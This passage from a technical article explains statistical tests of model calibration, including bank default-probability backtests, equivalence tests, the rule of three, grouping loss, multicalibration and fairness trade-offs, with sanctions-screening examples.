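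The ECB's test is one-sided, so only understated risk counts against a model. If none of the 500 customers had defaulted, the p-value would be above 0.99, although a correct PD of 1% would produce that result less than 1% of the time. A supervisor worries mostly about understated risk because it leaves a bank with too little capital. But overstatement is common. Casellina and colleagues found that the PDs reported by EU banks for smaller companies averaged 1.5 times the observed default rates. A bank that used the same test on clearances would not notice an overcautious model that sent analysts thousands of harmless payments. Döhler (2010) uses two-sided tests in *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures*, reasoning that a bank's own risk manager wants to find errors in both directions.

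Banks run the test once for each rating grade and once for the whole portfolio, so a model with ten grades needs eleven tests. They report the probability of default, the number of customers, the number of defaults and the p-value, but the instructions don't set a threshold for passing.

Two of the definitions affect what a pass means. The PD is the final figure that the bank uses to calculate its capital, including regulatory minimums and any margin of conservatism, so a poorly calibrated model may pass because the bank added a generous margin. The number of customers excludes those with outdated ratings or accounts, those who took over a guarantor's rating, and those whom the bank failed to rate properly. If these customers default more often than the rest, excluding them makes the result look better. The bank separately reports defaults among the first two of these groups, so an auditor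 can check them.

The ECB does not appear to have revised the test. It still collects a common set of validation metrics every year, according to its *Ongoing model monitoring*, and its *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) changed only how banks submit them. In April 2026, Casellina and colleagues still cited the 2019 document for the Jeffreys test. The ECB (2026) has updated its much broader guide to internal models. The 2019 instructions are not legally binding, but the ECB requires the reporting through decisions addressed to each bank.

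### Testing all the scores at once

The binomial and Jeffreys tests handle one group at a time. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test combines several groups in one statistic:

T = Σ (Dₖ − Nₖpₖ)² / (Nₖpₖ(1 − pₖ))

For each group k, the auditor takes the difference between the errors found and the errors expected, squares it, and divides by the variance that chance would produce. If the model is calibrated, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. (This holds for new cases. On the cases used to fit the model, the usual rule is two fewer.)

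For the 10,000 alerts in the earlier example, the groups at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 contribute 202, 3 and 95, so T is about 301. For a calibrated model with three groups, T would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a credible explanation for the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. But T grows in proportion to the number of cases. With the same error rates on 200 alerts, T would be 6.0 and the model would pass.

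The chi-square approximation needs a reasonable number of expected errors in every group. Döhler reports that groups of equal size give a better approximation than groups with fixed score limits, especially for probabilities below about 0.2. He adds that an auditor with a small sample can simulate the distribution of T instead of using the approximation. *Validation of Default Probabilities* warns that the choice of groups can heavily affect the result. Because T squares every difference, a high value does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

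Spiegelhalter's z, which the British statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986, avoids groups by using the Brier score. If a model is calibrated, its expected Brier score depends only on its stated probabilities pᵢ and equals the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The test measures how far the actual score is from this, in standard deviations:

z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √(Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

where yᵢ is again the outcome, 1 or 0. The 10,000 alerts had a Brier score of 0.0894, a calibrated model with the same scores would average 0.0740, and z is 9.1. Values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

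The weight (1 − 2pᵢ) is zero at a probability of 0.5, so the test ignores miscalibration there. Overconfidence at one score can also cancel underconfidence at another. Suppose a model gives 1,000 alerts a confidence of 0.99 and another 1,000 a confidence of 0.90, and makes 50 and 51 errors respectively. The two groups are wrong about equally often, so the difference in confidence is uninformative, and the alerts at 0.99 are wrong five times as often as stated. For these data z is exactly zero, but the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic is 188, which is a good reason to run both tests.

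### Showing that miscalibration is small

A model can pass any of these tests because it is calibrated or because the sample was too small to reveal that it isn't. Tasche compares a pass to an acquittal for lack of evidence. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) points out that a pass would show the null hypothesis to be true only if the auditor also controlled the test's power (its chance of detecting a wrong model). That is hardly ever possible, because a model can be wrong in many ways.

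*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) gives an example of a test with low power. The test draws a 95% confidence band for the true averages and rejects a model if any prediction falls outside it. It rejected only two overfitted models, and only under one of the ways of splitting the data between fitting and testing. This was partly because the method groups outcomes by predicted value, so it cannot detect a model that gives very different cases the same prediction.

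An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor sets a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable error rate. The null hypothesis is that the true error rate is at least that high, and the model passes only if the auditor can reject it. A small sample makes passing harder, so the supplier has a reason to provide more data.

The payment bank's auto-clear threshold of 0.98 implies that the bank tolerates an error rate of up to 2%. Suppose reviewers check 500 payments cleared at 0.99 and find five errors, the number expected at that score. An ordinary calibration test would find no discrepancy. But a model with a true error rate of 2% would produce five or fewer errors 6.5% of the time, so the auditor cannot rule out that rate at the 5% level. Four errors would have been few enough to rule it out. If the true rate is 1%, the auditor needs about 1,000 reviews for a roughly 80% chance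 of showing that it is below 2%.

The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because otherwise the supplier can argue for one just large enough for the model to pass. To also rule out underconfidence, the auditor adds a lower limit and a second one-sided test, and the model has to pass both tests.

*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to the whole calibration curve. Its method computes a band that contains the true curve with a chosen probability, assuming only that the curve never falls as the stated probability rises. If the entire band lies close enough to the diagonal, the auditor can conclude that the model is adequately calibrated at every score.

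Tasche applies the reversed test to loans in two versions, one counting all loans equally and one giving larger loans more weight. He would accept a bank's estimates as prudent only if both versions succeeded, but would raise an alarm if either indicated that the estimates were too low. In his example of 100 defaulted loans, losses averaged 2.1 percentage points higher than predicted when every loan counted equally and 9.8 points lower when weighted by loan size. A payments auditor could do the same using the value of each payment, since a model that errs mainly on large transfers is worse than its error count suggests.

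### Errors that come in clusters

All the tests so far treat cases as independent, but many borrowers default together in a recession. Banking supervisors usually describe this with a one-factor model. Each borrower's financial health is √ρ·X + √(1 − ρ)·ε, where X is the state of the economy, ε is the borrower's own luck, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The borrower defaults if the total falls below a fixed limit. The asset correlation ρ sets how much the economy matters. Given X, the probability of default is

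Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ·X) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a PD of 1% and ρ of 5%, the probability is 0.85% in an average year (X = 0) and 2.7% in a bad year that has about one chance in 44 of being exceeded (X = −2). The PD of 1% is right as a long-run average, but an auditor who looks at a single year may see something quite different.

Correlation between defaults greatly weakens the finding in the running example. Ten or more of the 500 borrowers would default in 3% of years if defaults were independent, but in about 12% of years if the asset correlation were 5%.

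More borrowers do not solve the problem, because they all share the same economy. The Basel Committee calculated how many defaults should count against a PD of 1% at the stricter 1% level:

| Borrowers | Independent defaults | Asset correlation 5% | Asset correlation 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 35 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 322 | 470 |

Casellina and colleagues simulated a binomial test that should have rejected 5% of correct probabilities of default. When defaults were correlated, it rejected between 10% and 37%, with the highest rate in the largest groups. They then tested 2,250 rating-grade results from 45 EU banks for 2017 to 2024. The ordinary binomial test flagged grades holding 16.7% of the banks' lending to smaller companies. Correcting for correlation between borrowers and across years reduced this to about 3%.

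The correction requires an assumption about the correlation, and it makes real errors harder to detect. In a Basel Committee simulation, PDs of 1% to 6% were all half a percentage point too low for five years. A test based on the average gap across the years missed this 37% of the time when defaults were independent and 86% when they were correlated. The Committee concluded that "no really powerful tests of adequate calibration are currently available" and suggested treating a failed binomial test as a reason for closer inspection rather than as a final judgment. Schechtman's *Joint Validation of Credit Rating PDs under Default Correlation* has since proposed tests that cover several grades together and focus on the risk of accepting a bad model.

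Repeated failures are more informative than a single one. Almost 85% of the banks that Casellina and colleagues flagged in at least five years also failed in 2024, whereas most banks with fewer failures had them in the earlier years.

Errors in clearance can cluster too. If one listed person makes 20 payments under the same misspelled name and the model clears them all, the result is closer to one error than to 20. Counting people instead of payments removes much of this dependence. A faulty update to the name-matching software is harder to deal with because it can affect many unrelated customers.

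### Many grades and very large samples

If a bank tests 20 perfectly calibrated grades at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm. If the grades are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, as Döhler notes. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. If the grade in the running example were one of 20, its Jeffreys p-value of 0.0205 would become 0.41, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

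Holm's method is less severe. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on, stopping at the first that is no longer significant. It gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and detects at least as many real errors. But any correction makes real errors harder to find, so an auditor who cares mainly about automatic clearances should name the scores above the threshold as the main test before seeing the data. That test then needs no correction. (The same problem arises when an auditor tests many groups of customers.)

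Testing only the whole portfolio avoids multiple tests, but errors in different grades can cancel out. In an example from Casellina and colleagues, a portfolio's PD and default rate are both 3.29%, but its riskiest grade has a PD of 8.92% and a default rate of 12%.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem to small ones, because the test can fail a grade over a small gap. In another example from the same paper, a grade has a PD of 0.83% and a default rate of 0.92%. It passes the binomial test with 500 or 3,000 borrowers but fails with 50,000, although the gap is only 0.09 percentage points. In the real data, one grade with 9,493 borrowers and about €29 billion of loans failed in 2023 with a default rate of 1.75% against a PD of 1.54%. The grade would have passed if its PD had been just 0.036 percentage points higher, and the share of lending flagged that year would have fallen from 17.2%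 to 13.5%.

An equivalence test handles the first of these examples better. Suppose the test allows a true default rate up to 0.25 percentage points above the PD, or 1.08%. With 50,000 borrowers, the 95% upper limit on the true default rate is about 0.99%, so the grade passes. With 500 borrowers, the limit is about 1.6% and the grade fails, because the sample is too small to show that the true rate is within the tolerance. Casellina and colleagues instead estimated how the errors affected capital. Raising every PD that failed the binomial test just enough to pass would have lowered the banks' combined Tier 1 capital ratio, a measure of their loss-absorbing funds, by 0.10 percentage points from 15.7%.

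### The rule of three

Banks want wrong clearances to be very rare, so reviewers may check hundreds of cases and find no errors at all. An observed error rate of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

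For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 error-free reviews, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The auditor needs about 3,000 error-free reviews (2,995 by the exact formula) to support a rate below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to support a rate below 0.01%.

If a sample of n reviews contains no errors, the Jeffreys test gives an upper bound of about 1.9/n on the error rate, so about 1,900 reviews would seem to be enough for a bound of 0.1%. This is fewer than the rule of three requires because the test's starting distribution puts a lot of its probability close to zero. An auditor who expects a dispute should use the rule of three.

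A plan for 3,000 reviews that allows no errors is also likely to fail a good system. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance of finding none is only 22%. Allowing a few errors improves the odds but requires a larger sample:

| Errors allowed | Reviews needed to support a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
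| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% |

The auditor has to choose a row before the review starts. If a supplier can extend the sample each time an error turns up, it gets several chances to pass, and the 95% no longer holds.

At the bank where only one alert in 1,000 is a true match, clearing every alert would give an error rate of 0.1%. To show that the model's error rate is a tenth of that, the bank would need to review 30,000 of its decisions and find no errors.

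The rule also assumes that the auditor drew the cases at random from all clearances and that the reviewers recognise every error. A stratified sample, which takes more cases from the riskier groups, needs a different calculation. If reviewers catch only 80% of wrong clearances, 3,000 apparently error-free reviews support an upper bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and the bank needs 3,750 to get back to 0.1%. The bank can estimate the detection rate by mixing in known true matches without telling the reviewers which cases they are.

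## What a calibrated score can hide

A model can pass every calibration test described so far and still make predictable errors. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that states a confidence of 0.8 for every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero because its stated confidence matches its accuracy, yet anyone who knew which questions involved that conversion could identify every wrong answer in advance.

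### Three sources of squared error

Dey and colleagues split the expected squared error of a rescaled score into three parts:

E[(Y − τ(P))²] = E[Var(Y | Z)] + E[Var(m(Z) | P)] + E[(τ(P) − q(P))²]

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, P is the original score, and τ(P) is the score after rescaling. Z is all the recorded information about the case, m(Z) is the true probability of a right answer given that information, and q(P) is the share of right answers at score P.

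The term with Var(Y | Z) is outcome noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if a model used the recorded information perfectly. The middle term is information hidden by the score, the spread in true probabilities among cases that share a score. The last term is mapping error, the squared gap between the score and the observed frequency.

If the model in the example had stated 0.9 instead of 0.8, its squared error would have been 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Correcting 0.9 to 0.8 gives 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The correction removes 0.01 of mapping error. The remaining 0.16 is all due to hidden information, because the type of question determines whether the answer is right, and a score that used the type could reduce the error to zero.

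Recalibration adjusts a model's scores after training to match observed frequencies. It corrects only the mapping error, because cases that had the same score before still have the same score afterwards.

Recalibration can hide more than the original score did. Most methods preserve the order of the scores, which is a problem when correctness falls as confidence rises. In the earlier bin, half the alerts scored 0.91 and were right 99% of the time, while the other half scored 0.99 and were right 91% of the time. The best order-preserving correction gives both halves 0.95. The result is perfectly calibrated, but it erases a real difference between the halves and leaves 0.0016 of avoidable squared error, which Dey and colleagues call a pooling gap.

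### Grouping loss

The grouping loss mentioned earlier measures the information that a calibrated score hides. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a calibrated model that gives a group of patients a 0.6 probability of cancer. Sixty per cent of them have cancer, but that could mean everyone in one half of the group and only 20% of the other half. A doctor who relies on the score would treat both halves alike.

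An auditor who has only scores and outcome labels cannot separate grouping loss from outcome noise. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the Brier score was 0.0894 and miscalibration accounted for 0.0022. The remaining 0.087 could all be chance, or much of it could come from distinctions that the model ignored.

An auditor has to look at the features of the cases to see where the errors fall. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 alerts scored at 0.99 involve Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, and that 105 of the 150 wrong clearances are among them. The model is then wrong on 21% of those 500 alerts and 1% of the other 4,500. Recalibrating the score to 0.97 would send all 5,000 alerts to an analyst, whereas with a score that took the spelling into account, the bank could clear 4,500 and review only 500.

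Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate grouping loss by dividing cases with similar scores into regions based on their features and comparing the share of positive outcomes in each region. If cases scored 0.7 fall into two equal regions with shares of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.1², or 0.01. The method gives only a lower bound because true probabilities can also vary within a region.

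That bound needs two corrections. Small regions differ by chance, which inflates the estimate. Wide score bins also inflate it, because they group cases that the model scored differently. With both corrections, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in widely used image and language models, notably under distribution shift, when the new cases differed from the training data.

Grouping loss is harder to trace when a network's internal variables are hard to interpret. An auditor who sees only the score cannot tell which distinctions the network discarded in computing it. The network may never have encoded the spelling of a name, for example, or it may have encoded the spelling and discarded it in the final step.

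Dey and colleagues looked for such discarded information in four small open language models that answered reading and science questions. They trained a separate predictor of correctness on each model's internal variables and answer probabilities. On the reading questions, using this predictor directly gave a Brier score 0.012 to 0.017 lower than compressing its output into a rescaling of the original score. Adding the internal variables to the full set of answer probabilities clearly improved the predictions in only two of eight comparisons, so an auditor cannot assume that a network's internal variables contain useful information missing from its answer probabilities.

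### Repairing a score and deciding whether to adopt the repair

An organisation often needs to correct scores for a new population before it has any outcome labels for that population. Dey and colleagues propose using older labelled cases to train a second model, called a probe, to predict whether the original model is correct. The probe then makes predictions for the new cases, and an analyst fits an order-preserving map from the original scores to those predictions. The probe can be wrong about individual cases without distorting the map, provided its errors cancel out among cases with the same score.

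In six tests where the new questions differed in difficulty, task or subject, the map's squared error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than that of a standard correction fitted to the old labels. The probe's own predictions had an even lower error in all six, because the map can pass on only the information in the original score. In another test, on 598 harder mathematics problems, the researchers had the language model reread each answer and judge whether it was true. The squared error was 0.213 for the original score, 0.197 after applying a map based on these judgments, and 0.155 for the calibrated judgments themselves.

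A lower squared error does not guarantee better decisions. One of the maps for mathematics problems lowered a model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With an acceptance threshold of 0.90, the share of answers accepted automatically fell from 73% to zero.

A repair may not improve the score, so Dey and colleagues also offer a rule for deciding whether to adopt one. The auditor starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets on the repair, one labelled prompt at a time. The stake grows when the repaired score has a lower squared error than the original and shrinks when its error is higher. If the repair is really no better, the stake cannot grow on average, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The stake required for adoption rises in proportion to the number of candidate repairs.

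When stored results were replayed under 47,400 allocations of the data, the betting rule adopted a repair that lowered the error on separate test cases in 42.95% of them, compared with 15.09% for a standard method that puts a safety margin around the average improvement. Neither rule adopted a repair that raised the error. More than 99% of the repairs chosen by betting used information beyond the original score, which suggests that information missing from the score mattered more than mapping error in these data. Both rules need a fair number of labels. On another score, with only 25 to 100 labels per comparison, neither adopted a repair.

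### Subgroup calibration and multicalibration

The errors on Turkish spellings are a failure of subgroup calibration, which is calibration that holds within each of several groups of cases as well as overall:

P(correct | stated confidence = c, group = g) = c

Calibration within each group is a stricter condition than overall calibration, but a model that meets it can still harm people. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that concentrates on predicting repayment among wealthier customers. It gives everyone in a poorer community the same low probability of repayment, the community's average. The scores are calibrated within the community, yet members who would certainly repay cannot get a loan.

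Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration on every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap, and each is defined by a simple rule, such as a combination of four recorded attributes or a small decision tree. If one of those rules picks out the reliable borrowers in the poorer community, their scores must be approximately calibrated too.

The collection of groups needs a limit. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always assemble a group of people who did better than predicted, and only a perfect model would be calibrated on every such group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that someone could have identified from the data beforehand.

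An algorithm can build a multicalibrated model by finding a group and a score level where the average prediction is off, shifting those scores, and repeating until it finds no more. A large shift also makes the model more accurate, so multicalibration adds almost no squared error. It cannot correct for biased outcome labels or for attributes that nobody recorded.

### Why auditors cannot check every subgroup

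The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features used to define them. Choosing four of 20 yes/no features and a value for each gives 77,520 possible groups. If every feature splits the alerts evenly and independently, each group contains one sixteenth of the 10,000 alerts, or 625. Dividing those into ten score ranges leaves about 60 alerts in each.

Testing all 77,520 groups at the 5% level would produce nearly 3,900 false alarms for a perfectly calibrated model. A Bonferroni correction would prevent most of them, but it would flag a group only if its p-value were below 0.00000065. A group of 625 would rarely meet that threshold unless the model were badly wrong.

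A summary measure weighted by group size can also stay low when a small group has a large error. For this reason, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports MaxECE, the highest ECE of any group, calculated from that group's cases alone. Chance inflates ECE most in small groups, so an auditor should compare MaxECE with the value that a perfectly calibrated model would produce on the same groups. These checks also require a list of groups, and *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) includes an algorithm that generates one from the recorded features.

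In theory, sample size is a smaller obstacle than computing time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the number of cases their algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring the number of groups doubles it. Halving the tolerance has a much larger effect, multiplying their bound on the number of cases by about 45. The running time grows in direct proportion to the number of groups, which rules out very large collections of groups.

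Searching for miscalibrated groups without checking them one by one would solve this, but that is a well-known hard problem. For each case, an auditor can calculate the residual, which is the outcome minus the stated probability. Finding a miscalibrated group then means finding a rule that picks out cases whose residuals average above or below zero. This is a form of agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that correlates with a set of labels without assuming that any rule fits them perfectly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that achieving multicalibration is as hard as a weak form of agnostic learning, so an efficient method for either would yield one for the other.

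Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved a similar equivalence for auditing systems that choose among many possible answers. Agnostic learning appears to be intractable even for halfspaces (rules that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold), and some natural audits are hard for the same reason. Gopalan and colleagues replaced the sharp thresholds with gradual ones, which makes the audit feasible for a fixed tolerance, but the running time rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks.

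These results cover the worst case, and ordinary data may be far easier to search. But they mean that an auditor cannot conclude that no miscalibrated group exists just because an auditing program finds none.

### Testing for subgroups that nobody named in advance

An auditor with a few thousand cases can ask the narrower question of whether any badly calibrated group exists. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. The auditor sets a tolerance, divides the labelled cases into two parts, and trains several models on one part to predict the residuals. These models then rank the cases in the other part from largest predicted error to smallest. If a badly calibrated group exists, its members should be concentrated near the top of the ranking.

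The test keeps a running total of the residuals in that order, after allowing for the tolerance. In a simplified version of the spelling example, the bank has corrected the 5,000 scores to 0.97, which matches the overall error rate of 3%, and tolerates an error rate of up to 4%. If the sorting works perfectly, the 500 alerts with Turkish spellings come first. They contain 105 errors where the tolerance allows 20, so the total climbs to 85. The other 4,500 alerts contain 45 errors where the tolerance allows 180, so the total then falls to −50. If every alert had a 4% chance of being wrong, the peak would exceed about 27 only 5% of the time. A peak of 85 is therefore strong evidence of a group with a higher error rate, and its position suggests how large that group is.

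The full test weights each residual by its predicted size and uses simulation to estimate how large a result chance alone could plausibly produce. Adding more models to predict the residuals reduces the test's power only slightly, and including different kinds helps. Feng and colleagues found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, were poor at finding the errors of another random forest because the original model had already learned most of what trees can learn.

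They tried the test on a model that predicted death within a year for patients at a San Francisco hospital. They trained the model on 250,000 patients and audited it repeatedly on samples of 4,000 to 8,000, with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. The test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods they tried. Follow-up plots showed that the model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. An audit by age alone, or by score alone, could easily have missed this error.

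Feng and colleagues assume that cases are independent, but several answers to the same prompt are not. Dey and colleagues designed a test for that situation using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The test takes pairs of answers to different prompts and multiplies together their two residuals and the similarity of the cases. If the model tends to err in the same direction on similar cases, the products are positive on average. The test leaves out pairs from the same prompt because answers to one prompt often share a mistake, which would look like evidence of a wider pattern. In a payments audit, the auditor could treat all of one customer's payments like answers to one prompt.

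In simulations, Dey and colleagues gave a model two equally common subgroups. At every score, one was right 5 percentage points more often than stated and the other 5 points less often, so the errors cancelled out. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the kernel test detected the problem as follows:

| Labelled prompts | Runs in which the test found the hidden error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.65% |
| 500 | 44.45% |
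| 2,000 | 97.90% |

A test that used only the scores could not detect this error at any sample size. When the error was the same for both subgroups, however, the score-only test did better than the kernel test, finding the error in 67.7% of runs with 500 prompts compared with 55.8%, so an auditor has reason to run both. The simulations favored the kernel test by giving it direct access to the variable that defined the subgroups. The kernel test detects only errors that vary with the features the auditor supplies, so an auditor who did not record the spelling of names would not find the bank's problem.

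### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Even when an auditor checks two groups and finds the scores calibrated in both, people in one group may suffer more errors than people in the other. Some such difference is almost unavoidable when the groups have different base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved one version of this. Take a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of those who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

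(1 − b)x + by = b, so x = (1 − y) × b / (1 − b)

One form of equal treatment requires people who reoffend to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and people who do not reoffend to have the same average score, x, in both groups. If the score is calibrated within each group, x = (1 − y) × b / (1 − b), where b is the group's base rate. When base rates differ, x and y can both be the same in the two groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, with base rates of 51% and 39% and an average score of 0.6 for reoffenders in both groups, people who do not reoffend score 0.42 on average in the first group and 0.26 in the second.

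Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for yes/no decisions. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags as high-risk, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The definitions alone imply that

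FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the tool flagged 60% of reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flagged in each group reoffended, it would wrongly flag about 42% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of the white defendants who did not.

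| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 306 | 234 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 204 | 156 |
| False positive rate | 204 / 490 = 42% | 156 / 610 = 26% |

The same arithmetic applies to sanctions screening. Suppose 1% of alerts are true matches in one group of customers and 0.1% in a second group. In both groups, the system escalates 90% of true matches, and 20% of the alerts it escalates are true matches. The system then delays 3.6% of the innocent customers who trigger an alert in the first group and 0.36% in the second.

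### What the theorems leave open

Calibrated scores can sometimes give equal error rates, although many readers take these results to rule that out. Kleinberg and colleagues compare average scores, and Chouldechova assumes equal predictive values at the threshold, which calibrated scores do not always have. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) showed that a calibrated score can lead to equal error rates at a single threshold shared by both groups.

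Calibrated scores can produce equal error rates in two groups with different base rates. Suppose 51% of one group and 39% of the other reoffend, and a yes/no rule has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups. In the first group, 71% of the people the rule flags reoffend, as do 31% of the others. In the second group, the figures are 60% and 22%. If each person's score is the reoffending rate for their group and category (flagged or not flagged), all the scores are calibrated. A threshold of 0.5 then reproduces the original rule, with its equal error rates.

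With this approach, the score takes only two values in each group, so it may hide far more than a finer score would. A flag means a 71% risk in one group and a 60% risk in the other. The approach also requires features that predict the outcome well enough in both groups. Reich and Vijaykumar found that better data widens the range of workable solutions, while a threshold close to 0 or 1 narrows it. Auto-clear thresholds are usually close to 1.

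Equal ranking ability is easier to achieve. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two groups with base rates of two thirds and one third, in which every score equals the person's true risk. The scores are calibrated and rank people equally well in both groups. Petersen and colleagues consider calibration and equal ranking ability the right two requirements for a score that informs a human decision, and treat the fairness of the decision separately.

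Calibration is a more suitable criterion than equal error rates when people need to know the actual risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are excellent. Yet on the sunny days, the forecast is much worse for the rainier city, and equalising the two cities' forecasts for those days would make the forecasts less accurate. Similarly, Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and lowering their predicted risk to equalise error rates would mislead the people who most need the prediction. Multicalibration would require accurate predictions within the Ashkenazi population, so a company could not base the risk on ancestry alone.

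Error rates matter more when a wrong decision burdens someone who has done nothing to deserve it. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone flagged as high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between two groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. With penalties 12 months apart and false positive rates of 42% and 26%, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate serve almost two months more on average. The same difference in error rates would be much less troubling if a flag brought extra support instead of a longer sentence. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also accept that equalizing error rates can be a deliberate correction when a group's higher measured risk reflects past discrimination.

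A bank should check that its scores are calibrated within each group, because its threshold works as intended only if they are. It should also compare the groups' rates of false escalation, because false escalations harm innocent customers.

The conflict is less severe if small differences are acceptable. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that with a small margin of error, many models can have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, even when base rates differ moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness in their sense requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but how near depends on the margin. For example, if two groups have base rates of 51% and 39%, a model that catches 70% of reoffenders in each group and has predictive values of 85% and 80% has false positive rates of 13% and 11%,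 differences that many people would accept.

When events are rare, a margin in percentage points can hide a large disparity. The false escalation rates of 3.6% and 0.36% would pass a five-point margin, even though innocent customers in one group are ten times as likely to have a payment held up. An auditor of clearance decisions should therefore set the margin as a ratio.

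## Laboratory experiments on model confidence and its correction

Laboratory researchers know the right answer to every case before they start, while a bank may wait months for outcome labels. The researchers can therefore check thousands of decisions at once, change one part of a model and measure it again. Many of these experiments use image classifiers because large collections of labelled photographs are easy to obtain.

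### Overconfidence in neural networks

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes/no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues trained networks on six image sets and four document sets and reported that this was no longer true. One image set, CIFAR-100, contains small colour pictures in 100 categories. On this set, LeNet, an older five-layer design, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5% because its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

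To look for causes of miscalibration, the researchers varied one design choice at a time. Expected calibration error (ECE) grew when they made a network deeper or wider, and when they weakened weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal weights small. They suggest that the cause is the training objective, which is to minimise log loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence. In the later stages of one training run, the log loss on new images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have kept training.

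Later networks did not all follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Some of the most accurate new designs, including the Vision Transformer, were also among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence in a still newer generation. One network, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet pictures but had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because it was underconfident. The older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. An auditor therefore can't assume that a neural network is overconfident.

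### Four methods of recalibration

Recalibration uses labelled cases from outside the training data to learn a map from old scores to new ones. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the raw score z:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

The logistic regression that estimates the calibration slope and intercept can also correct the scores. Because it fits only two numbers, a few hundred labelled cases may be enough if they include a fair number of errors. It preserves the order of the scores as long as the slope is positive. It fails when the true relationship between scores and outcomes doesn't follow an S-shaped curve.

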